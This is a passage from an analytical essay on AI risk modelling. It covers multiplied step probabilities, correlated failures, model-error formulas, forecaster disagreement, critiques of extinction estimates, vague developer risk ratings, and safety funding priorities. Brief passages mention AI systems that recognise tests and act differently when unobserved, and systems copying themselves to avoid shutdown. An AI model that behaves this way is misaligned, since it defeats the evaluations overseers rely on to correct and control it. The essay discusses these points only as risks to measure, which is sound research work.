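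Other model structures raise the estimate. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in succession. Soares argued in response that catastrophe may be the default, and that several things have to go right to avoid it. Some invented figures show how much this matters. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a 60% chance, the risk is 4.7%. If survival requires four successes and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 41% and the risk is 59%. Neither 60% nor 80% looks extreme, and someone who hasn't thought much about the subject might accept either set of figures.

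People also tend to make errors on such questions that lower the total. They hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened before they judge the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps then gives a low total almost regardless of the subject. In a model with many ways to fail, the same hesitation would produce a high total. To find out how much of a result comes from the model's structure, an analyst could ask the same people to fill in both versions.

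### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying separate estimates also assumes that they are independent, and Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified in AI risk models. An AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it.

Suppose an attack has four steps and experts give AI a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. But suppose the experts say 50% because they don't know whether the AI system is strong, with a 90% chance at every step, or weak, with a 10% chance. If both are equally likely, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, more than five times as often, even though the estimate for each step is still 50%.

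Layers of protection can all fail for the same reason. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which humanity survives as long as one of several layers holds. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone with no idea how likely each is to hold should put the chance of doom higher than it first appears. If four layers each have a 50% chance of failing independently, all four fail about 6% of the time. If they instead fail only from one shared cause, such as a race between companies, all four fail 50% of the time. Adding a fifth layer halves the first figure but leaves the second unchanged if the same cause would defeat that layer too.

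Modellers could estimate these connections, but their number grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count 10 possible pairs in a model with 5 factors and 45 in a model with 10. Experts would have to supply a figure for each pair that matters, and they may know even less about how two factors vary together than about either one alone. SaferAI left such connections out of its cyber models for this reason. It takes less work to run the model twice, once with all the steps independent and once with a single hidden factor that makes them succeed or fail together. If both runs lead to the same decision, modellers don't need to estimate each pair.

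### Asking for the total instead

A 2026 exchange in the comments under SaferAI's account of its cyber models concerned the last step of the test, looking for what a model leaves out. SaferAI had asked experts to estimate narrow quantities, such as an attacker's chance of completing one step, and multiplied the answers. A critic named Fabien guessed that SaferAI would get a more accurate total by describing the AI system to the experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year.

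His main reason was that the product ignores how people react. If attacks become very profitable, far more criminals may attempt them. As losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may eventually step in. The easiest targets may run out. AI may help defenders find flaws in their own software, but it may also enable unprecedented attacks. Fabien called these crucial considerations because any one of them could greatly change the total, and he thought an expert asked for the total would at least try to allow for them.

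Suppose a type of attack costs $20m a year and AI doubles its chance of success. Multiplying the two gives $40m. If the higher profits attract 50% more criminals, the cost rises to $60m. If victims then improve their defences enough to halve the chance of success, the cost falls to $30m. SaferAI's formula includes the number of attackers and the chance of success, but its models hold defences fixed and don't include the effect of one factor on another.

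The SaferAI team agreed that this fixed picture was probably the biggest drawback of its models. It still defended narrow questions, because they are easier for experts to answer and show where the risk comes from. It also pointed to a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking questions up. The team noted that these studies were old and might not apply here.

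SaferAI had found it easier to reach agreement on narrow questions, but Fabien thought this was a poor reason to prefer them. Fabien argued that if experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the answers, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions at least ensure they all picture the same one. It conceded that letting each expert imagine their own scenario might average out some errors, and that it had not tested this.

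Fabien has shown that the models leave out things that could matter more than the factors they include, but not that experts can account for all of those things in their heads. He also said that he didn't know the field well. SaferAI has shown that its method makes each assumption visible, so a critic can find missing ones, but it hasn't shown that the totals are accurate. It also admitted that the benefit of asking narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined.

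An experiment could settle which method is more accurate. Researchers would randomly divide cybersecurity experts into two groups and ask both about losses that someone will count anyway, such as next year's insurance claims for ransomware in several industries. One group would estimate the totals directly, while the other would estimate the factors for the researchers to multiply. A year later, the researchers would check which forecasts were closer and how often the true totals fell inside the stated ranges. The experiment would need dozens of such questions, because with one or two the better method could easily lose by chance.

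The group that estimates totals would add little to the cost, because each expert would give only five figures per round, one for each level of AI ability, whereas each of SaferAI's experts gave 50. Recruiting a second group is likely to be harder, since most of the experts SaferAI approached for the first one didn't take part. SaferAI says it wants to use both approaches and check one against the other, but has lacked the time and the money to pay more experts.

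If direct estimates turned out to be more accurate, a regulator enforcing a limit on yearly losses would have good reason to prefer them, but a developer would still need narrow estimates to choose which step of an attack to block. The evidence so far doesn't justify trusting either kind of estimate for enforcing such a limit.

### The chance that the model is wrong

However carefully modellers look, they may miss something. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a formula for taking this into account. They used it on claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, had almost no chance of destroying the world. For a harmful event X:

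P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

The argument behind an estimate is "sound" if it is correct and "flawed" if it contains a serious mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. A published estimate usually gives only P(X | sound), the probability of X if the argument is sound.

Suppose a safety team puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 100 chance that its model has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The full calculation is:

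(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00001099

That is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. Checking the model for flaws would therefore help more than refining it. If the team refined the model until the stated risk was 1 in a billion, the true figure would only fall to about 10 in a million, whereas an outside review that halved the chance of a flaw would lower it to about 6 in a million.

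A possible flaw in the model matters less when the estimate is larger. Carlsmith's 5% would become 6% if there were a 1 in 5 chance that his model was flawed and the risk in that case was 10%. A flaw can also make an estimate too high. If a model gives a risk of 50% but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the combined estimate is 36.5%. So the formula is mainly a reason to doubt very low estimates, such as the claim of less than 1 in 400 trillion for a reactor's emergency shutdown.

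The model can't supply P(flawed) or P(X | flawed), so someone has to judge them using outside evidence, such as how often similar models have needed major corrections. These judgements will be rough, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the chance of a flaw is zero.

### Experts and superforecasters

Experts disagree about the largest risks, so users may be less willing to accept fragile models. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

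The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether discussion would reduce such disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a structured debate between 22 participants. The "concerned" group consisted of experts, and the "sceptical" group was mostly superforecasters. Their median estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a factor of more than 150. The gap is much wider than in the tournament, partly because the institute chose participants who disagreed.

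Neither side moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups' estimates for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 40% and 30%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong.

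A risk model is supposed to help by showing which step people disagree about. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a case where one did. Twenty-two organisations had argued for years over what to do with disused oil platforms off California, and 20 of them agreed on a plan once they had a shared model. But they were choosing between known options for structures that engineers could inspect. The same article notes that the superforecasters agreed with the AI experts on many specific predictions and still rejected the conclusion. Some found no particular flaw in the argument but thought that long, abstract arguments are often wrong. No step in Carlsmith's table represents that objection, and better estimates of the steps won't answer it, though the formula for model error can include it in the chance of a flaw.

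The two groups are closer on more concrete risks. The institute's chief executive has said that experts and superforecasters have so far been relatively well aligned on how AI affects biological and cyber risk, although some of the cyber research is unpublished. This is encouraging for teams that model particular kinds of misuse, but the two groups could both be wrong.

Forecasters' record on AI progress gives some reason to doubt their calibration. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests that dates in older risk models are more likely to be too late than too early. But one surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are badly calibrated, and accuracy about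 a mathematics contest is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, shows how an error of this kind gets into a risk estimate. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a system released in April 2025 had already reached it by the time the institute published the study.

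By the experts' own reasoning, their 0.3% estimate of the current risk was five times too low, because it did not account for a fact that someone could check with a test. They also thought that safeguards on AI systems, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. The 0.3% figure was out of date on publication, but the conditional estimates remain usable when the facts change, provided the experts were right about what the test means.

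### Catastrophes that leave no data

Some critics think that no amount of work of this kind can produce a number fit for public policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the extinction probabilities cited in policy debates rest on personal judgement. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count, and there is no accepted theory from which to calculate the answer, as astronomers can with the path of an asteroid. The essay argues that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It does not oppose such forecasts in academic work or their private use by companies.

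This is a strong argument against a law that rests on one person's 5% estimate. It is weaker against using a model to choose between research projects, because a funder restricts nobody's freedom and has to judge the risk anyway. It is also weak against the cyber models, since criminals carry out ransomware attacks every day.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that much of the value of forecasting unprecedented risks, for policymakers, comes from identifying what would happen before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of probabilities matters less. If so, a model can be useful even when its overall probability estimate is worthless, as long as it lists the right warning signs. But that list comes from scenario building, so this argument doesn't support paying experts to estimate probabilities.

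Jan and Charbel reply that AI will improve continuously enough for researchers to keep measuring it. This is partly convincing, but continuous progress in abilities doesn't guarantee a continuous rise in harm. For example, if a catastrophe requires ten steps, AI could improve gradually at all of them and the harm could still rise suddenly.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
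|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

Someone who tested each step of an attack would see steady progress and could calculate what was coming, while someone who watched only for completed attacks would see almost nothing until quite late. This supports Jan and Charbel's advice to measure the steps. But the calculation depends on having the right steps, because a new shortcut that avoids half of them would raise the risk without changing any test result.

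Measurement is less reliable for loss of control. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested. A system that behaves differently during tests could show smooth, reassuring progress until it had an opportunity to act otherwise. This is less of a problem for misuse, because a criminal's success depends on what the system will do when someone asks for help.

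### Checking parts of a model

People usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as an insurer might check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues call validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling, because the events that matter most have not occurred and people have documented few near misses. Even in cybersecurity, where incidents are common, damage figures for the same period vary widely between sources, so a model may look accurate against one source but not another. Incident records also rarely show whether the attacker used AI.

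The workshop participants didn't agree on what standard a model should have to meet, but they suggested some partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, which means varying each input across its plausible range and recording how much the result changes. If a large change in one factor barely affects the total, the team can stop worrying about that factor. Another is to repeat the elicitation with different experts and see whether the same factors come out as most important. These checks can reveal that a model is unstable, but passing them doesn't show that it is correct, since a model with a missing step may give the same wrong answer every time.

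Comparing several models helps with missing steps, provided that different people build them on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend this approach, citing meteorologists, who combine weather models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record on which to base the weights. Agreement among five models is weak evidence if all five use steps from the same catalogue and estimates from the same experts. Using language models as the experts adds a problem the paper calls circularity, because the estimates of what AI can do then come from the kind of system being assessed.

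The most promising check is to test one part of a model at a time. Several developers and evaluators already run controlled uplift studies, and a modelling team could write down its estimate of the uplift before such a study and compare it with the result. Suppose the team's experts estimate that AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, but in the study it rises only to 15%. The team then has reason to lower that estimate and to doubt the same experts' estimates for similar steps. Jackson and colleagues describe studies designed for this purpose as a concrete and underexplored area of research.

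Such a study can't show how many people would attempt an attack or how defenders would respond, which are the most disputed parts of many models. For these parts, the workshop participants proposed keeping a list of every assumption, the evidence for it and the team's confidence in it. They broadly agreed that a team should revise its model on fixed dates and also when something on the list changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. By that standard, the biological risk study would have needed revising almost as soon as it came out.

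## How false precision arises and how to limit it

Even a well-made estimate can mislead people who take it to be more exact than it is. Suppose a risk model puts deaths from AI-assisted attacks at 2,000 a year, with a range from 20 to 200,000, and a newspaper reports only the 2,000. The modellers stated their uncertainty, so the mistake is in the newspaper's report, not the model, and more research on attackers wouldn't correct it. But if attacks actually killed 3 million people a year, the estimate itself would be wrong, and printing the range wouldn't have helped.

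Suppose AI is estimated to cause 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 20 to 200,000. A minister might compare the 2,000 with 3,000 deaths a year from a well-measured danger, such as house fires, and decide that AI is the smaller problem. With a range that wide, nobody knows which is larger. The single figure also leaves out most of the expected harm. If there is an 80% chance that the true toll is 2,000, a 10% chance that it is 20 and a 10% chance that it is 200,000, the expected toll is about 21,600 deaths a year, roughly seven times the toll from fires.

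A single figure can replace a range even when the author prefers the range. Bates preferred a diagram of the full spread of results but also gave 1.6% as a "headline figure", which is much easier to repeat than a diagram.

### The case against extinction probabilities

In the 2024 essay discussed earlier, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic and argue that none works for human extinction from AI.

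An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases. A car insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, and it can tolerate that much variation. People estimating AI risk have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as their similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

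A deductive estimate is derived from a theory, as astronomers' estimates of asteroid risk are. Some forecasters have tried to do the same for AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption far weaker than the ones used for asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

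That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records, which people usually use to decide which forecaster to trust, are almost no help in judging forecasts of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Compared with a perfect forecaster, someone who says 60% about events that happen 80% of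 the time does worse by an average of 0.04 per question, but saying 1% about events that happen 1 time in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001, though it is 100 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join AI safety groups and forecasting communities. They add that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers can't interpret consistently and end up treating as vague fears again. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

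### Replies to the critics

*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, said the essay misunderstands Bayesian reasoning. For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, so anyone can assign one to an event that has never happened. This reply misses the essay's main argument. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign such probabilities, but they object that P(doom) estimates are too unreliable to justify restricting what people may do.

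A reader raised a better objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and the reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but the reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high.

The dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof, which more accurate forecasting wouldn't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who want to restrict AI, so they leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. Someone who thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe would count the same unreliable estimates against release.

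Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers can't use risk scenarios without estimates to make trade-offs, because they have to compare the risks with costs and benefits.

Grossi is more pessimistic about estimates of AI doom, because nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive. In the earlier example, four independent layers of protection left a risk of about 6%. Adding a fifth item for "other ways to survive", also at 50%, halves the risk to 3.1%. If that item covered four separate ways, each at 50%, the risk would drop to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown item a number or even a range, so the total probably can't have one either. Unknown routes to disaster could also push the figure up.

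### What rounding costs

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rounding makes forecasts less accurate, which it would not do if the detail in a probability were meaningless. The study used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about subjects such as elections and whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to mimic vaguer ways of speaking and measured how much the Brier score worsened. With three levels, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

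| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 31% | 562% |
| Three levels | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels | 2% | 40% |
| Seven levels set by US intelligence in 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

Superforecasters lost far more because their original forecasts were so accurate. Their median losses were smaller, at 142% for two levels and 10% for seven equal levels. Ordinary forecasters lost only 2% on average with seven levels, which could be due to chance.

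People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they could learn from the results. But a forecast of extinction from AI may cover 75 years, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction occurred. The rounding study gives mixed results for the lowest probabilities, where estimates of catastrophe usually lie. Rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates between 0 and 14% to a single value reduced accuracy on average but improved it slightly at the median.

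The study therefore supports using numbers for questions that resemble the tournament's, such as how much ransomware will cost next year. It offers almost no evidence that anyone can distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance.

### How people respond to numbers

Opponents of numerical estimates often worry that readers will trust the numbers too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

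In one experiment, participants read about proposed actions such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, while others read that the chance was 65%. If numbers create an illusion of certainty, the second group should have been keener to act. Instead, the numbers made people more cautious:

| Group | Change in support for acting, on a seven-point scale |
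|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | 0.10 lower (could be chance) |
| 199 officials, hostage raid only | 0.81 lower |
| 1,458 people online, three scenarios | 0.45 lower |

The second group of officials also became almost a full point more willing to wait for further information. However, the hostage scenario included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore shows that people can cope with numbers that come with such a warning, but not how they would react to a bare "2,000 deaths" in a headline.

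Using numbers caused more problems for the people making the estimates. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online estimated probabilities for 35 questions, mostly about facts such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrase group.

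The size of this gap depends on how researchers convert phrases into numbers, and another conversion method reduced it to 6%. The gap came mainly from the weakest participants, and percentages made no significant difference among those who scored better than the median. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of training can markedly reduce this kind of overconfidence.

The two studies suggest that numerical estimates from practised people are informative, and that asking unpractised people for percentages makes them more overconfident. Most specialists in cybersecurity or biology have little practice at stating probabilities, so a modelling team could give them an hour's training and some test questions with known answers before asking for estimates. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, two hours of preparation for nine experts would cost $1,800, far less than correcting a model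 built on badly overconfident answers.

### What institutions do with estimates

An organisation can misuse an estimate even if everyone in it understands probability. Suppose a developer may release an AI system only if it adds less than $50m a year to expected losses. The developer's risk model multiplies four factors and produces an estimate of $70m. If the team lowers each factor by 10%, the estimate falls to $46m and the system passes. Experts disagree by far more than 10% about most such factors, so each change would be easy to defend.

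This can happen even if the team is honest. It has a strong reason to look for mistakes after a result of $70m and hardly any after a result of $46m, so mistakes that make the estimate too low are more likely to survive. In an article about insurance, *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Sandberg (2015) makes the general point that results become biased when people have strong incentives to catch one type of error and weak incentives to catch another. A developer could guard against this by settling its assumptions before calculating the total and having an outsider review any later change.

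Managers can also use a model to avoid responsibility. A release committee may approve a system because the estimate is below the limit, without asking whether the estimate makes sense. If something goes wrong, the committee can blame the model, and the modellers can say they only advised. Sandberg suggests that organisations check whether their staff follow standards mindlessly or are afraid to speak up. It would also help if one named person had to explain each release decision without relying on the estimate alone.

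Risks without a number may get no attention. Suppose a company has $10m to spend on safeguards. Its models predict losses of $60m from cyberattacks and $40m from fraud, but it has no estimate for loss of control. If it divides the budget in proportion to the estimates, it will spend $6m on cyberattacks, $4m on fraud and nothing on loss of control, although a missing estimate doesn't mean that the risk is zero. The company should set money aside for risks it can't estimate before dividing the rest.

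Sandberg mainly worries that a whole industry may rely on the same few risk models, partly because regulators push companies in the same direction. Suppose five AI companies each have a 1 in 10 chance of using a risk model that misses a serious danger. All five would miss it 1 time in 100,000 if their models fail independently, but 1 time in 10 if they share one model. The Code of Practice could increase this risk if its requirement for state-of-the-art methods leads every signatory to adopt the same one.

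### What "very low" means

Avoiding numbers also causes problems. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. But they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good and approved the plan.

Anthropic's 2026 ratings of its own systems are similarly hard to interpret. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the system contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions was "very low but not negligible". In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes its tests, that catastrophic risks from releasing it remained "low" with current safeguards. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong,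 the company also rated this system's alignment risk as low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

The "very low" rating soon returned in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, which applies it to alignment risk but adds that the risk is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives Claude Fable 5 the same rating and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the risk rating for Opus 5 as very low, but again higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

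An outsider can't tell from these words how the danger changed. The "low" used in May may have meant more risk than the "very low" used earlier in the year, or Anthropic may have chosen it because the statement about catastrophic risks covered more kinds of harm. "Higher" doesn't show how much higher. If the chance of a catastrophe rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, some people would call it very low both times. The US intelligence scale at least attaches percentages to its terms, but its lowest term, "remote", covers chances of 1% to 5%. Those chances would be alarming for a catastrophe.

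Vague ratings are also hard to prove wrong, because analysts can reinterpret them after the event to deflect criticism. Psychologists call this elastic redefinition. An organisation can also move its own limits even when they are set in words. According to the LessWrong critique, Anthropic raised one threshold while calling the change a clarification, so a system that stays below the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

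Anthropic can reasonably decline to give a number, because nobody has the data to calculate the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe through its own actions, and a figure such as 0.02% would invite all the criticisms that Narayanan and Kapoor make. But the company could define its terms without claiming to have measured anything. It could say, for example, that "very low" means its staff would be surprised if the yearly chance were above 1 in 10,000, and list the test results that would change the rating. Outsiders could then at least check whether it used the same standard each time.

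### Ways to report uncertainty

A modelling team could present the estimate of 2,000 deaths in several ways. The details here are again invented.

| Method | What the reader sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 to 200,000 a year, most likely 2,000 | Each side can quote the end that suits it |
| Order-of-magnitude band | 1,000 to 10,000 a year | Looks more certain than the full range |
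| Rival models | 300, 2,000 and 40,000 from three teams | Costs about three times as much |
| Published assumptions | 2,000 if 40 groups attack, 1 in 20 succeeds and each success kills 1,000 | Takes time to read and check |
| Ranking only | Second largest of five risks | Hides the size of the risk |

Reporting ranges takes almost no extra work, because most elicitation procedures already collect them. They should appear wherever the central figure does, including in the summary and the press release. The team should also remind readers to use the average for budgets and the top of the range for limits. But experts often make their ranges too narrow, and a range calculated from one model doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

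Bands stop readers from attaching meaning to the difference between 2,000 and 2,100. The loss of detail is probably small for most forecasters, judging by the rounding study's results for seven levels. For catastrophes, though, each band should be ten times as high as the one below it, because seven equal bands would put chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 in the same band. Bands also create artificial jumps, since 9,900 and 10,100 deaths fall in different bands. An estimate ranging from 20 to 200,000 touches five bands, so naming only the middle one is still false precision.

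Comparing estimates from separate teams that model the same risk shows how much the answer depends on who built the model, which a range from one model can't show. The extra work is worthwhile for a high-stakes decision that is hard to reverse, such as the open release of a very capable system, but probably not for a routine update. The teams need different experts and assumptions, or agreement between them will be little evidence that their estimates are right.

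Publishing a model's assumptions lets critics replace a figure they doubt and see how the estimate changes. In the table's example, someone who thinks that only 1 attack in 200 would succeed can reduce the estimate to 200 deaths without rebuilding the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. However, most readers will never look at the assumptions, and some assumptions may be too dangerous to publish.

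Reporting only a ranking avoids quoting a total that nobody trusts. Rankings are safer for comparing safeguards against one attack than for comparing unrelated risks, as earlier examples showed. They are a poor guide to how much to spend, because the second largest of five risks could be almost as large as the first or a thousand times smaller. Without the estimates, readers also can't see how easily the order might change.

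For most risk models, reporting a range with its main assumptions gives the most benefit for the effort. A band works well in a short summary, as long as the summary also gives the number of other plausible bands.

### When to withhold a number

A risk modeller from the MTAIR project, quoted by Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, argues that people care about the probability of doom only as it relates to specific decisions. The modeller would therefore begin by working out which probabilities would change a decision. The same approach can show whether to quote the estimate of 2,000 deaths:

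- If the limit is 1 million deaths a year, the whole range from 20 to 200,000 is below it, and the estimate helps.
- If the limit is 10, the whole range is above it, and the estimate helps again.
- If the limit is 5,000, the central figure suggests that the system is safe enough, but the range includes tolls 40 times the limit.

In the last case, the team should tell the committee that the model can't settle the question and explain which assumption would have to be firmer before it could. It should not give the central figure on its own. The full range may still be useful for another decision, such as how much to spend on research.

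A team should withhold the total when it can't defend even a range. At present this applies to the probability of human extinction from AI, at least as a basis for law. Grossi suggests giving a conditional number instead, such as the risk if the known ways to survive are the only ones. A team can also publish estimates for the individual steps it has evidence for, along with the warning signs that would change its mind. A policy paper shouldn't include a survey average without the respondents' reasons, because nobody can explain to the public where the number came from.

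Withholding an uncertain estimate has drawbacks too. Officials still have to decide, and they may rely on a worse number from someone else or on a private guess that nobody can check. A company could use uncertainty as an excuse to hide an alarming result, so it should decide what it will publish before it runs the model, and show regulators the full results whether or not it publishes them.

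## What the same effort would do in other safety work

A specialist who spends three months on a risk model gives up whatever they would have achieved in that time by testing an AI system, building a filter or securing a data centre. Five kinds of safety work compete with risk modelling for money, and some also compete for the same people.

| Work | How it lowers risk | What a risk model would add |
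|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations and uplift trials | Developers find a dangerous ability in time to restrict it | A list of the tasks that matter to the harm |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Filters block harmful requests, and monitors catch agents that misbehave | The step to protect first |
| Alignment and interpretability | Systems pursue the intended aims, and people can check that they do | Little, apart from a list of possible failures |
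| Provable guarantees | A mathematical proof rules out certain failures | The failures and conditions that the proof must cover |
| Security and resilience | Thieves can't steal the model, and attacks do less damage | An estimate of which target is worth protecting |

Most of these uses need a scenario, and few need an estimate.

### Where the people and money are

The field is small enough for one team to make a visible difference. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, with 600 in technical research (up from 300 in 2022) and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy (up from 100). A reader commented that the count probably misses dozens of organisations that do some AI safety work. Even on the published count, five more risk modellers would increase the total by less than half of 1%.

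Funding has grown quickly too. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists 189 grants worth $324.3m from its main AI fund for 2025 and 75 worth $240.6m so far for 2026, according to a post on Manifund, a charitable funding site. The average grant has nearly doubled, from $1.7m to $3.2m. The public list omits some very large grants, including $160m to the organisation Resolution and more than $70m over two years to Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351m in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people into the field).

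Other funders also concentrate on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI alone obtained more than $30m in commitments in 2025.

These totals don't show how much went to risk modelling. A small grant would probably help a lot, since SaferAI has said it lacks the money to pay more experts, but there would soon be too few experts to spend a large one on. One percent of $351m would buy about 350 sets of expert estimates at SaferAI's price of $10,000 each, but only nine of the 43 specialists it approached took part in its first set.

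### What 53 experts ranked highest

The best public evidence on priorities comes from *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers, to rate 105 areas of technical research. Only 53 replied, and each rated only areas in fields they knew.

Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10bn. Tractability meant whether another $10m over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each question.

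| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 9 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
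| Data centre security | 34 | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 |

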